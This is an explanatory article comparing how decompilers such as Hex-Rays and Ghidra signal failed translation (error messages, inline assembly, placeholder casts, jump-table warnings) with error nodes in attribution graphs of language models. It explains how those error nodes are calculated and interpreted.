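# Failure markers in decompiler output and error nodes in attribution graphs

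## What are decompilers and attribution graphs, and what does it mean for them to mark a failure?

A decompiler is a program that translates compiled machine code into text resembling a programming language, usually C. An attribution graph is a diagram of how a language model arrived at one output on one prompt. It is drawn in terms of features, which are patterns in the model's internal activity that people can often name. Both explain a system that is nearly unreadable in its raw form. Both are also incomplete, and signs of this appear as odd-looking code in decompiler output and as nodes labelled as errors in attribution graphs. An analyst who relies on either needs to know how informative those signs are.

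### From source code to machine code and back

Programmers write source code, and a compiler translates it into instructions that a processor executes. The compiler drops much of what the programmer wrote because the processor doesn't need it. *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (Shimane, Yoda and colleagues, 2026) lists the lost information as variable and function names, comments, and most type information. Loops and conditionals turn into jumps, and a data structure may survive only as a set of memory accesses at certain offsets from a starting address. Decompilation builds a higher-level program from what remains and aims for one that behaves the same as the original, but because of these losses it generally doesn't recover the original source.

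A disassembler only translates each machine instruction into a readable form, producing assembly code. According to Hex-Rays' *Introduction to Decompilation vs. Disassembly*, a decompiler's output is usually five to ten times shorter than a disassembler's. Hex-Rays sells a decompiler, so it has a commercial interest in this figure.

The listings below show all three forms of a function that fills in a small record with the start of a buffer, its end, and some flags. The source and decompiled versions are shortened from an example in *A Taxonomy of C Decompiler Fidelity Issues* (Dramko, Lacomis and colleagues, 2024). The assembly is a hand-written equivalent for a 64-bit Intel processor, not compiler output.

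Source:

```
void init(Encoder *e, char *buf, long size, int flags) {
    e->start = buf;
    e->end   = buf + size;
    e->flags = flags;
}
```

Assembly:

```
mov  [rdi], rsi        ; store buf at the start of the record
add  rdx, rsi          ; size + buf
mov  [rdi+8], rdx      ; store the sum 8 bytes in
mov  rax, rdi          ; copy the record's address
mov  [rax+16], ecx     ; store flags 16 bytes in
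ret
```

Pseudo-code:

```
long long init(long long a1, long long a2, long long a3, int a4) {
    *(_QWORD *)a1        = a2;
    *(_QWORD *)(a1 + 8)  = a3 + a2;
    *(_DWORD *)(a1 + 16) = a4;
    return a1;
}
```

The C-like text that a decompiler produces is usually called pseudo-code. Here it differs from the source in two ways that matter later. First, forced type conversions, or casts, have replaced the record. For example, `*(_QWORD *)(a1 + 8)` means "treat the number a1 + 8 as the address of an eight-byte value". Second, the function now returns something, though the original returned nothing. This is probably because programs on such processors return results in the register `rax`. This function happens to leave an address there, and it is hard to tell from the machine code alone that the address isn't a result.

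Real decompilers work in several stages. *A Formal Semantics for P-Code* (Naus, Verbeek and Ravindran, 2022) follows the first few instructions of a program through Ghidra, the decompiler that the US National Security Agency released as open source in 2019. Ghidra first breaks every assembly instruction into simpler steps in its own language, P-Code. In the paper's example, a single comparison became thirteen steps. Ghidra then deletes steps that have no effect, works out how the function uses its stack memory, maps the possible routes through the code, and writes C from the result. Errors can enter at any stage. In the version that Naus and colleagues examined, the later form of P-Code often gave the wrong destination for conditional branches, although a separate Ghidra interface gave the right one whenever they checked.

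### From activations to attribution graphs

A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which adds its output to them. The running total is called the residual stream. Attention layers move information from earlier tokens to later ones. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers work on each token's vector separately and do much of the nonlinear processing.

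Many neurons inside the MLPs respond to a mixture of unrelated things, probably because a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons. This makes individual neurons hard to interpret. One way around this is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network, trained separately, that rewrites a vector of activations as a sum of a few features from a very large dictionary. A transcoder uses the same kind of dictionary to predict an MLP's output from its input, so it can replace one of the model's computing steps rather than describe a state of the model as an SAE does.

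Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built the method that most of this literature now follows, at the AI company Anthropic. They use cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), whose features read the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If *x* is the residual stream at a layer, the feature activations there are

*a* = JumpReLU(*W*<sub>enc</sub> *x*),

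where *W*<sub>enc</sub> is a learned matrix and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The estimate of an MLP's output is a weighted sum of the active features at that layer and the layers before it. Training minimises the squared distance between estimate and true output, plus a penalty on feature activity. These two aims conflict. A closer fit usually takes more active features, and more active features make the explanation harder to read, so something always remains unfitted. The largest dictionary that Ameisen and colleagues trained, for the model Claude 3.5 Haiku, had 30 million features.

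Replacing every MLP output with the transcoder's estimate gives a replacement model, which roughly approximates the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested replacements for an 18-layer model on a sample of prompts with the easy cases removed, and the best one chose the same next token as the original on 50% of them. Small errors in early layers feed into later ones and grow.

Researchers can close the gap for a single prompt. They run the original model, record its attention patterns and hold them fixed, and add back at each layer whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. The result is a local replacement model, whose output on that prompt is identical to the original's by construction. But as Ameisen and colleagues point out, two systems can produce all the same numbers and still use different mechanisms.

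An attribution graph is a diagram of the local replacement model's computation. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the candidate outputs, and the added-back errors. Each edge gives the direct effect of one node on another, calculated as the source's activation times a weight. The edges into a feature add up to the input that the feature received, but only when the edges from error nodes are included. *CodeCircuit* (2026), which uses a variant with a separate transcoder for each layer, describes the error term as in effect a bias, meaning a constant added to the sum without explaining where it came from.

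In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model is given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and completes the made-up acronym with "DAG". The attribution graph has paths from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for saying their initials, and from those features to one for saying "DAG". The full graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so people read a pruned version. With the default settings, pruning removes about nine nodes in ten and reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth.

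### Where the comparison comes from

Researchers have commonly compared studying a neural network to reverse-engineering a program since at least June 2022, when Chris Olah, who also worked on *Circuit Tracing*, set out the comparison in an informal note, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*. He compares the network's parameters to a compiled binary, its architecture to the processor, its activations to the program's memory, and a feature to a variable. (He credits the comparison of parameters with instructions to earlier work by Chelsea Voss and others.) Someone reverse-engineering a binary has to divide its memory into pieces that can be understood separately, then work out what each one represents. Olah thinks the same is true of activations, and that finding the right pieces is arguably the central task.

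Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, uses the same analogy to define the whole field in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*. He compares getting from learned weights to readable algorithms with getting from a binary to source code. He also discussed the analogy with Itay Yona, a professional reverse engineer, and reports in *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability* that the underlying mindset in the two fields seemed fairly similar to him.

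Olah's note does not discuss decompilers, or what a reverse engineer's tools do when they fail. There seems to be no published work that extends the analogy to failure signals in any detail, so the comparison has to be reasoned from two separate literatures. The closest work uses attribution graphs to detect errors made by the model. *CodeCircuit* looks in them for signs that code written by a model is incorrect, and *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) looks for signs of a faulty reasoning step. The failure signals compared here concern faults in the explanation instead. Either kind of fault can occur without the other, since a graph may give a complete account of how a model reached a wrong answer, or a very poor account of how it reached a right one.

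The analogy also has a weakness when it comes to failure signals. If a decompiler leaves a few processor instructions untranslated, an analyst can look up their documented meanings. An attribution graph preserves the vector of leftover activations exactly, but there is no documentation to explain what that vector means.

### Failure markers and silent errors

A failure marker is any visible sign in an explanation that some part of the original was not translated or reproduced. In decompiler output, failure markers include the casts in the listing above, untranslated machine instructions, and jumps with unknown destinations. In an attribution graph, they are the error nodes. A silent error is a place where the explanation is wrong or incomplete and no marker indicates this. The line `return a1` is a silent error because it is ordinary C, and an analyst who had never seen the source would have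 no particular reason to question it.

The acronym graph probably contains a silent error too. "National" has almost no influence in it, although the word's initial follows the prompt's open bracket. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word matters mainly by affecting where the model attends. Their method holds attention patterns fixed without explaining them, and the error nodes record only what the transcoder missed in the MLPs. If they are right, the graph omits part of the mechanism and has no error node to mark the omission.

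A decompiler has no source code to check its output against, so it prints a cast when its own type analysis fails. An error node is the difference between the model's true activations and an approximation of them. Error nodes are therefore probably more dependable markers, at least for the quantities for which someone thought to calculate this difference.

A tool can remove failure markers without recovering the missing information, and the resulting code can be less faithful to the original program. Liu, Raff and Micinski (2026), in *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less*, compared traditional decompilers with language models that rewrite decompiler output into clean C. They ran the original and rewritten functions on the same automatically generated inputs and checked whether the results agreed. One such model, LLM4Decompile, removed 4,253 of the 4,358 placeholder names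 and types in Ghidra's output. On 291 functions from real software libraries, the share that compiled rose from 75% to 90%, but the share that behaved like the original on every test input fell from 74% to 62%.

Liu and colleagues describe this as a move from "visible unknowns" to "confident inventions". To turn an access at some raw offset into normal-looking C, the model has to supply a field name or type that the binary does not contain, and sometimes it supplies a wrong one. Among functions that compiled, 53% of those with at least one such invention behaved incorrectly, compared with 20% of those without. Liu and colleagues concede that harder functions may lead to both more inventions and more mistakes, so these figures do not prove that one causes the other. Still, a system that edited more cautiously, removing only 16% of the placeholders, stayed close to Ghidra, with 69% of functions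 behaving correctly. However, the placeholders are also among the most common reasons that raw Ghidra output fails to compile.

### Three questions to ask of a marker

A marker's usefulness depends on whether it appears whenever something is wrong, whether it appears only then, and whether it points to the right place.

The `return` line and the missing role of "National" are both failures on the first count. Such misses do the most harm when the markers are otherwise good, because a reader who has learned to trust the markers will also trust the unmarked parts.

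False alarms are harder to define because they depend on what the analyst wants to know. Dramko and colleagues separate correctness issues, where decompiled code does something different from the original, from readability issues, where it does the same thing in a form that is hard to interpret. All three casts in the listing are readability issues, since the lines store the right values at the right addresses. The casts are a justified warning for an analyst reconstructing the record's layout, but noise for one who only wants to know what gets written to memory. False alarms are even harder to define for error nodes, because a dictionary of features hardly ever reproduces a vector perfectly, so some error is present almost everywhere. An analyst therefore learns very little from the presence of an error node and has to look at its size and its effect on the output.

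A marker's position does not always show where the failure occurred. The three casts are on separate lines, but all of them appear because the decompiler did not recover that `a1` is a pointer to a record. Interactive decompilers let the analyst supply that type in the function's first line, and all three casts then disappear. The casts appear where the type was needed, a few lines below the declaration that lacks it. Similarly, an error node belongs to a specific layer and token, but that position alone does not establish that the computation the features missed took place there.

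## How does a decompiler show that it has given up?

Markers in decompiler output range from casts, which are among the least noticeable, to error messages in place of the pseudo-code, which are the most noticeable. A prominent marker doesn't necessarily mean a large loss, and a two-line comment can take the place of hundreds of missing lines of code.

### Refusing a whole function

Hex-Rays' *Troubleshooting* page divides failures into crashes, internal errors, graceful failures, incorrect output and unclear output. An internal error means that one of the decompiler's own consistency checks failed. The user gets an error code and can't decompile anything else before reloading the database. A graceful failure affects a single function. The decompiler shows an address and a reason, such as `804D5DD: call analysis failed`, and produces no pseudo-code for that function. The page lists 31 possible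 reasons, some as mundane as a missing licence. These are the ones that matter most here:

| Message | What triggers it |
|---|---|
| cannot convert to microcode | The decompiler can't translate an instruction into its internal language |
| call analysis failed | It can't work out how a call passes its arguments, or how many there are |
| positive sp value has been found | The stack pointer seems to be higher than when the function began |
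| switch analysis failed | It can't work out where an indirect jump may lead |
| invalid basic block | A stretch of code doesn't end properly, for example because it jumps out of the function or runs into bytes that aren't instructions |
| stack frame is too big | The function seems to use more than 1 MB of stack |
| too big function | The function exceeds a size limit |

The decompiler gives the "too big function" error when a function exceeds a size limit, whereas the other errors mean that a step of the analysis has failed. In Hex-Rays' *Igor's Tip of the Week #166*, the decompiler refuses a function about three times as large as the default limit of 64 kilobytes. The limit exists to keep decompilation fast, and the analyst can raise it and try again, so a refused function may still be easy to translate.

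The manual calls "call analysis failed" the most painful message. Programs for 32-bit Intel processors usually pass arguments by pushing them onto the stack before a call. The decompiler has to match pushes to calls using each function's prototype, the declaration of its arguments and return value. In the manual's example, the code pushes three values and then calls `f1` and `f2`. According to the recorded prototypes, `f1` takes three arguments and removes them from the stack itself, and `f2` takes one. The calls therefore need four arguments, but the code pushes only three, so the decompiler stops. At least one of the prototypes is probably wrong, but the mismatch doesn't show which.

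The stack-pointer errors also come from inconsistent bookkeeping. The stack pointer is the register that holds the address of the current end of the stack. On Intel processors it goes down with every push and up with every pop, and it should be back at its starting value when the function returns. IDA, the disassembler in which the Hex-Rays decompiler runs, keeps a running total of these changes. If the total is wrong, IDA may print "sp-analysis failed" in the disassembly, and the decompiler may fail to decompile the function. But according to Hex-Rays' *Igor's tip of the week #27*, the decompiler often recovers and produces reasonable output. In those cases an analyst who reads only the pseudo-code may miss the warning.

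Hex-Rays also now decompiles some code that it used to refuse. The message "exception analysis failed" should no longer appear, because the current version ignores exception handlers and decompiles everything else. Most analysts would probably prefer incomplete pseudo-code to none, but they now get no warning that the handlers are missing.

### Instructions left in assembly

Inline assembly is a much smaller admission of failure. The decompiler translates the function but copies the instructions it can't express in C into the pseudo-code as they are. Hex-Rays' *Igor’s tip of the week #71* gives an example from the firmware of a PowerPC device, which contains these two lines:

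```
_R29 = (unsigned __int16)word_3FFFD4;
__asm { mtsprg0   r29 }
```

The instruction `mtsprg0` copies a value into a special register, which the firmware probably uses when it handles exceptions. Ordinary application code generally doesn't contain such instructions, so Hex-Rays doesn't support them by default. It still identifies which registers they use, and it creates stand-in variables such as `_R29` for their inputs and outputs. The reader can therefore see which instruction is untranslated and which value it receives.

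The analyst can also tell Hex-Rays to display such an instruction as a function call. A call to a function named after the instruction then replaces the assembly in the pseudo-code. This is easier to read, but it adds no information about what the instruction does.

In the same example, one variable remains orange, which means its value may be undefined. Hex-Rays uses red for variables that overlap in memory because it couldn't assign them separate places. These colours are failure markers too, but they vanish when someone copies the pseudo-code into a plain text file.

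Inline assembly in Hex-Rays leaves a gap of one instruction, but an unknown instruction in Ghidra can remove the rest of the function from the output. In an older version of Ghidra's source code, one setting makes the decompiler skip the instruction and another makes it stop with an error. Without either, it ends that path through the function and prints "Unimplemented instruction - Truncating control flow here". The output then omits any code that the program can reach only through that instruction. Ghidra prints a similar warning when it meets bytes that don't form a valid instruction.

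### Jumps that leave the function

Machine code doesn't always show where one function ends and the next begins, so the decompiler has to infer it. If a jump leads outside the inferred limits, Hex-Rays may print something like `JUMPOUT(0x401234)` to show that the pseudo-code doesn't include the destination. The *Troubleshooting* page also lists jumps out of the function as a cause of the "invalid basic block" error, so Hex-Rays sometimes refuses to decompile the function instead.

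Ghidra prints a comparable warning, "Function flows out of bounds", at the head of the function, with a comment that gives the two addresses. But Ghidra depends less on stored boundaries. Its *Program Annotations Affecting the Decompiler* explains that the decompiler works out the extent of a function afresh each time by following the code from the first instruction. If the stored boundary is wrong, the usual symptom is that a click in the pseudo-code unexpectedly jumps to another function.

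A jump out of a function can be legitimate. When a function ends by calling another, compilers often save an instruction by replacing the call with a jump, and the second function then returns directly to the first one's caller. This is called a tail call. A decompiler that mistakes it for an ordinary jump will either report that the jump leaves the function or, if the destination is computed, look for a jump table.

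### How a decompiler recovers a jump table

A switch statement chooses between many cases according to the value of one variable. Compilers often store the address of each case in a table, and the program jumps to the address the variable selects. This is an indirect jump, because the instruction specifies how to calculate the destination instead of containing the address itself. The small example below uses hand-written assembly for a 64-bit Intel processor, with all addresses in hexadecimal.

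```
void handle(unsigned cmd) {
    switch (cmd) {
        case 0:  open_file();   break;
        case 1:  read_file();   break;
        case 2:  write_file();  break;
        case 3:  close_file();  break;
        default: report_error();
    }
}
```

```
401000  cmp  edi, 3             ; compare cmd with 3
401003  ja   401030             ; if it is higher, go to the default case
401005  mov  eax, edi           ; copy cmd
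401007  jmp  [402000 + rax*8]   ; jump to the address in slot number cmd

402000  401010, 401018, 401020, 401028   ; the table, eight bytes per slot
```

Ghidra's documentation of its jump-table code, read together with the source, gives roughly this procedure:

1. Find the jump. Ghidra follows the code from the first instruction and puts every indirect jump on a list. It turns to the list only after it has traced everything it can reach otherwise, which here includes the default case at 401030.
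2. Find a model that fits. Ghidra has several models of how compilers build jump tables, and it tries them in turn. In this example the destination is whatever address is stored at 402000 plus eight times `cmd`.
3. Bound the index. The branch at 401003 diverts every value above 3, so only 0, 1, 2 and 3 can reach the jump. A branch that limits the index like this is called a guard. The copy of the source at Rust Digger shows that Ghidra keeps a record of each guard and the variable it constrains.
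4. Read the table. Ghidra emulates the calculation for each of the four values and collects the addresses 401010, 401018, 401020 and 401028.
5. Check the addresses. If there is only one destination, the jump probably isn't a switch at all. If the later entries look implausible, Ghidra cuts the table short and prints a warning.
6. Carry on from the destinations. Ghidra traces the code at each new address, which may uncover further indirect jumps.
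7. Label the cases. Once it has the whole function, Ghidra fits the model again and works out which value of the original variable leads to which address. Had the cases been 10 to 13, the compiler would probably have subtracted 10 first, and this step would restore the original numbers. If the table now has a different size, Ghidra either goes through another round or prints a warning.

Finally, Ghidra hides the guard and the address calculation. What remains is a `switch` with four cases and a default, much like the source.

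IDA relies more on recognising how particular compilers write switches. According to Hex-Rays' *IDA C++ SDK 9.4*, it compares the instructions before a jump with known sequences, allowing for independent instructions in a different order, unrelated ones in between, and some optional or alternative instructions. This should work well for compilers whose sequences have already been described, and less well for new ones. Some failures are due more to an old analysis than to the program. Hex-Rays advises users of old databases to delete and recreate an unrecognised jump, because newer versions handle switches much better.

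### When the recovery fails

Suppose that the programmer has promised the compiler that `cmd` is never above 3. The compiler can then leave out the comparison and the branch that follows it, and nothing in the function limits the index any more. Ghidra has no obvious way to tell where the table ends. If none of its models fits, the output will look roughly like this:

```
void handle(uint param_1) {
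    /* WARNING: Could not recover jumptable at 0x00401007. Too many branches */
    /* WARNING: Treating indirect jump as call */
    (*(code *)table[param_1])();
    return;
}
```

Ghidra's source code shows where the second warning comes from. When recovery fails, Ghidra turns the jump into a call to an unknown function and puts an artificial return after it. Ghidra finds code only by following control flow, so it never reaches the four cases and leaves them out of the pseudo-code. Here that omits only four short lines, but a switch in a program that interprets commands may have hundreds of cases, and the same two warnings would appear in place of all of them.

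When Hex-Rays can't decompile part of a function, it typically rejects the whole function with the error "switch analysis failed" or "invalid basic block". The analyst can't overlook the error, but loses the parts that the decompiler could have translated.

Ghidra's warnings can also appear where there is no jump table. *Fix virtual method calls in decompiler (ARM/ARM64)*, a Ghidra GitHub issue copied by Lightrun, describes a short ARM64 function that only calls a virtual method of another object. The program looks up a virtual method's address in a table while running. Because this is a tail call, the compiled function ends in a computed jump, `br x3`. Ghidra printed both warnings, followed by a line that called the right method.

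The first warning is a false alarm, since there was no switch to recover. Analysts shouldn't take its stated reason, "Too many branches", literally, because the jump goes to only one method. Treating the jump as a call was correct, but the pseudo-code left out the arguments, an object and a number, that the machine code passes to the method. A commenter saw the same behaviour on other processors and traced it to an earlier stage that checks for tail calls but skips indirect jumps. An experienced analyst might recognise the pattern, dismiss both warnings and miss the real error in the next line.

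A decompiler's settings can also cause this kind of trouble. In Lightrun's *decompiler misinterpreting x86 switch boundaries* (2022), a user reported an odd `if (true)` and a switch that Ghidra hadn't laid out properly. The user had turned off the option that removes unreachable code. According to a reply, Ghidra therefore kept the guard it would normally have deleted, and the extra branch prevented it from arranging the code as a normal switch.

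### Placeholder types, byte helpers and casts

Less explicit markers are part of the code itself. Ghidra's type `undefined4` means that only the value's size, four bytes, is known. Hex-Rays' `_QWORD`, which appeared in the first listing, and its four-byte counterpart `_DWORD` also indicate a value's size but not whether it is a number, an address or something else. These markers are fairly informative because they show what the decompiler did recover.

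Other notation deals with parts of values. In Ghidra, `text._8_2_` refers to two bytes that begin eight bytes into `text`, and `CONCAT44(a, b)` joins two four-byte values into one of eight bytes. Hex-Rays uses `LOBYTE(x)` for the lowest byte of `x`. Such helpers may reflect only how a particular decompiler writes code, even though they look like signs of lost information. In an example from Dramko and colleagues, a source line sets one bit of a variable called `sreg`. Hex-Rays uses two statements and a `LOBYTE` for this, whereas Ghidra prints `sreg = sreg | 0x80`. Wherever they found a helper of this type in Hex-Rays' output, Ghidra's output did not have one.

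Casts are harder to interpret because they have two different causes. Some appear because the decompiler couldn't determine a type, like the three in the first listing, and others because C requires them. If `total` and `count` are whole numbers, `(double)total / count` gives a fraction, but without the cast C would round the result towards zero. A cast like this isn't a failure marker, because the machine code contains an instruction for the conversion, and the programmer probably wrote a cast too.

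Many casts are both required by C's rules and a sign that the decompiler couldn't recover a type. C doesn't allow a program to read through a `void *` pointer, which is an address with no information about what is stored there, and Hex-Rays checks that its output never does so. If the decompiler can identify a value as an address but can't determine what it points to, it has to print a cast to follow C's rules, but the underlying reason is the missing type.

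A decompiler may need a cast even when it knows every type. Compilers sometimes set two neighbouring fields of a record with a single instruction, but C has no way to assign to two fields at once. Ghidra then prints either a cast or an artificial name such as `struct1._20_4_`, although it has an option that tries to split the assignment in two.

In the firmware example, the instruction behind `(unsigned __int16)word_3FFFD4` loads two bytes and fills the rest of the register with zeros. The cast expresses this filling and would be redundant if the variable had an unsigned type. An analyst can't tell from this line whether the programmer converted a signed number on purpose or the decompiler assumed the wrong type.

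Dramko and colleagues' taxonomy has 15 main categories and 52 labels in all, counting subcategories, but it does not separate casts by cause. Its category for casts covers any that appear in the decompiled code but not in the source, or the reverse, so a cast that the programmer wrote and the decompiler reproduced doesn't count as an issue. Making this comparison requires the source, which an analyst usually doesn't have. An analyst can instead supply a plausible type and see whether the cast disappears. Dramko and colleagues consider cast issues, like awkward ways of accessing memory, mechanically fixable once the correct types are known. Finding those types is hard because programs with different types can compile to identical machine code.

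They also compared four decompilers on the same 25 functions. The counts below cover two ways of writing access to a record's field, and expressions that aren't equivalent to the source.

| | Hex-Rays | Ghidra | Retdec | Angr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field reached by pointer arithmetic | 20 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Field written as an array element | 8 | 4 | 0 | 20 |
| Expression not equivalent to the source | 9 | 2 | 28 | 52 |

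Angr produced none of the pointer arithmetic that makes the other decompilers' output look strange. It often wrote fields as array elements instead, which look like ordinary C and give the reader less reason for suspicion. Yet it had by far the most expressions that behaved differently from the source, so counting odd-looking expressions would be a poor way to judge which decompiler to trust. The table doesn't show that tidier notation leads to errors, because the sample is small and many of angr's errors were extra arguments in function calls, which have nothing to do with how it writes fields.

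The actual errors are hard to count without the source code. *FidelityGPT* (2025) notes that research has not yet produced broad, automated methods for detecting where decompiled code departs from the original. An analyst therefore has to judge most unusual casts and helpers individually.

### How far a marker stands from its cause

Inline assembly appears exactly where the problem is, because the problem is a single instruction. Most other messages appear where two pieces of information conflict, and the wrong one may have come from somewhere else.

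Hex-Rays explains an example of the message `804D5DD: call analysis failed`. The instruction at that address is a call, and the four pushes before it look normal, but the called function's prototype is wrong. IDA had generated a prototype with one large record instead of four separate arguments, and had placed the record among the function's local variables, where no argument should be. Deleting the prototype lets the decompiler derive a new one, and the caller then decompiles correctly.

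The called function has its own marker, "function frame is wrong". In a follow-up, Hex-Rays clears this marker by deleting and recreating the function. The function then decompiles without an error message, but part of the pseudo-code is still wrong because the bad prototype remains.

Stack-pointer errors can also appear later in the code than the mistake that caused them. *Tip of the week #27* uses a copy of Windows Notepad in which two paths lead to the same instruction, and IDA's running total is 12 bytes on one path and 8 on the other. The mistake is several instructions before the paths meet, at a call to a function whose name ends in `@4`. By convention, this suffix means the function removes four bytes of arguments from the stack. But this function receives its argument in a register and removes nothing, probably because the compiler optimised the call after the name was fixed. The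 name came from Microsoft's own debugging symbols, so even information from the program's maker can cause errors in the analysis.

In a second example from Notepad, the total goes wrong immediately after the call that IDA misread. IDA treated the called function as removing 20 bytes from the stack, although the code had pushed only 12. The function's last instruction confirms that 12 is correct. The marker is one step from the cause here, so a brief check of the called function is enough to identify the error.

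A wrong function boundary can be more confusing. In an example from tdmathison, IDA ended a function at address 00537E0F and reported "sp-analysis failed" there, although the code clearly continued. The code decompiled as expected once the whole stretch was redefined as one function. A `JUMPOUT` at the end of a function can have the same cause. It gives the jump's correct destination but suggests that the code there belongs to another function, when the jump may be ordinary and the boundary wrong.

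Decompilers often get function boundaries wrong after calls that never return, such as a call to a routine that ends the program. The bytes after such a call may be data or the start of another function. If the tool treats the call as returning, it continues into those bytes and eventually reports an invalid block or a bad instruction. Marking the called function as non-returning fixes this, though that function may be far from the address in the message. A training course for Ghidra describes an analyser that looks for such functions and lets the user set how much evidence it requires. A lower threshold catches more of them but presumably raises the risk of cutting off code that does run.

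A failure in one place can come from a problem that affects the whole program. In Lightrun's *Ghidra cannot disassmble many bytes for ARM binaries in Thumb mode*, the reply to a user with a badly recovered switch explains that the program used `BL`, normally the call instruction, to make long jumps, so Ghidra had created functions where there were none. The reply calls the switch the least of the binary's problems and recommends changing how Ghidra analyses the program from the start.

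These examples come from tutorials and bug reports, which over-represent faults that somebody managed to trace, so they can't show how often a marker is close to its cause. In several of them, though, the address was a good place to start, because the cause was in the called function or a few instructions earlier.

Ghidra's display of warnings adds a small uncertainty. Ghidra attaches each warning to the address of an instruction and prints it above the line of pseudo-code that includes that instruction. If simplification has removed every visible trace of the instruction, Ghidra moves the warning to the closest related line, usually in the same block of code. It leaves out comments on code that it considers unreachable, and it probably leaves out its own warnings about that code too, since it adds them to the output in the same way.

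## How is an error node calculated, and what does it measure?

An error node holds the part of an MLP's output that a transcoder failed to reproduce at one layer and one token. It is calculated by subtracting the transcoder's output from the MLP's output. Its importance is harder to measure, because the same error can strongly affect one later feature and have no effect on another.

### The part of the output that the features miss

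Because the features of a cross-layer transcoder also write to later layers, the estimate of the MLP output at layer ℓ adds up contributions from every layer so far:

*ŷ*<sub>ℓ</sub> = *W*<sub>1→ℓ</sub> *a*<sub>1</sub> + *W*<sub>2→ℓ</sub> *a*<sub>2</sub> + … + *W*<sub>ℓ→ℓ</sub> *a*<sub>ℓ</sub>

Here *a*<sub>1</sub> stands for the feature activations at layer 1, and the learned matrix *W*<sub>1→ℓ</sub> holds the vectors that those features write to layer ℓ. If *y*<sub>ℓ</sub> is the MLP's true output, the error term is

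*e*<sub>ℓ</sub> = *y*<sub>ℓ</sub> − *ŷ*<sub>ℓ</sub>.

Some researchers instead train a separate transcoder for each layer, so only that layer's features enter the estimate. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) use this version in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* for Gemma-3-4B, a Google model that takes images as well as text. They write the error as MLP(*x*) − TC(*x*), where TC is the transcoder.

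Every MLP has one error term per token. The 18-layer model that Ameisen and colleagues studied has 17 MLPs, so a ten-token prompt gives 170 error nodes. With their largest dictionary for that model, an average of 88 features are active per token, so the same prompt gives about 880 feature nodes. Unlike a feature node, which represents one pattern, an error node combines all the reconstruction error for one MLP at one token.

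Real activation vectors have thousands of numbers, but suppose one has only two and the MLP's true output is (2.0, 1.0). Feature P contributes (1.2, 0.4) and feature Q contributes (0.5, 1.0), so the estimate is (1.7, 1.4) and the error is (0.3, −0.4). The estimate is too low in the first number and too high in the second. The error term corrects both, so part of it may cancel something that the features wrongly added. In a cross-layer transcoder, that unwanted part may come from a feature several layers earlier.

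### Adding the errors back

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) build local replacement models for Qwen-3, Alibaba's family of openly available language models. They add the errors back and hold the attention patterns and normalisation denominators at their recorded values. The attention patterns determine how strongly each token draws on each earlier token. The model divides a vector by a normalisation denominator before passing it to a layer, to keep the vector's size under control.

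Both quantities normally change with the activations. Once they are held constant, one feature affects the next only through adding vectors and multiplying them by fixed numbers. Each feature still has its threshold, but the input to that threshold is a sum, so an attribution graph can divide it into exact shares.

The local replacement model matches the original at every layer. Suppose the residual stream going into some layer is the same in both models. Attention moves the same information with the same weights in both, so the MLP input is also the same. The original model then adds *y*, and the local replacement model adds *ŷ* + *e* = *ŷ* + (*y* − *ŷ*) = *y*, so the input to the next layer is the same too. Both models start from the same tokens, so they match all the way to the output.

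This argument holds however bad the estimate is. With no features, *ŷ* would be zero, the error would be the MLP's whole output, and the match would still be perfect. An exact match is therefore no evidence that anyone has understood the computation. Similarly, a decompiler could copy every instruction of a function into inline assembly, and the result would compile into a program that behaves just like the original without the analyst having learned anything.

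An error term preserves less than inline assembly does. Inline assembly still works when the program receives new input, whereas an error term is a vector recorded on one prompt, like a function call replaced with the value it once returned. This is why, as Hanna and Ameisen point out, the local replacement model behaves identically to the original only on the input it was built for. Perturbation tests are needed to determine whether it would react to a change in the same way.

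Restoring the true values keeps errors from building up from layer to layer, because the features at every layer are computed from the original model's activations. The size of an error node at a late layer therefore reflects how well the transcoder performs on correct input, without added error from earlier layers.

### From an error to a later feature

The edge from an error node to a later feature has the weight

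*A* = *e*<sup>T</sup> *J* *w*.

Here *w* is the feature's encoder vector, the direction in the residual stream that the feature responds to. The matrix *J* describes how the frozen model carries a vector from the error's position to the feature's, summed over every route. The vector can stay in its own token's residual stream, or attention heads can move it to a later token in one or more steps. Edges from features use almost the same formula, with the source feature's activation and the vectors it writes in place of *e*.

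In the invented example, suppose a later feature at the same token has the encoder vector (1, 2) and nothing alters the MLP output before it reaches that feature. Feature P then contributes 1.2 + 2 × 0.4 = 2.0, feature Q contributes 2.5, and the error contributes 0.3 − 2 × 0.4 = −0.5. The total is 4.0, the same as the MLP's true output would contribute. Without the error, the later feature would receive 4.5.

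A second feature, with the encoder vector (4, 3), receives 4 × 0.3 − 3 × 0.4 = 0 from the same error. The length of an error vector is therefore a poor guide to its importance. A short one can matter more than a long one if later features respond more strongly to its direction.

Hanna and Ameisen calculate *J* for all routes at once by running a gradient calculation backwards from the target feature through the frozen model. The gradient at each earlier position measures how strongly the target responds to each direction, and multiplying it by the error vector stored there gives the edge weight. A single backward pass produces all the edges into one feature. Building a whole graph takes seconds for the smallest Qwen-3 model and a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter version.

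### Why no edges lead into an error node

The calculation treats each error term as a constant, so nothing earlier in the graph can affect it (Ameisen et al.).

Errors have causes in the original model. The MLP and the transcoder both read the residual stream, so the difference between their outputs depends on everything that earlier layers wrote there. But explaining this dependence would require analysing the MLP itself, which researchers train a transcoder to avoid. Also, a feature's input is a sum in which each term belongs to one source, but an MLP's output depends on combinations of its inputs, so there is no single correct way to divide an error among the nodes that led to it. Researchers could estimate edges into error nodes, but these would not be exact like the other edges.

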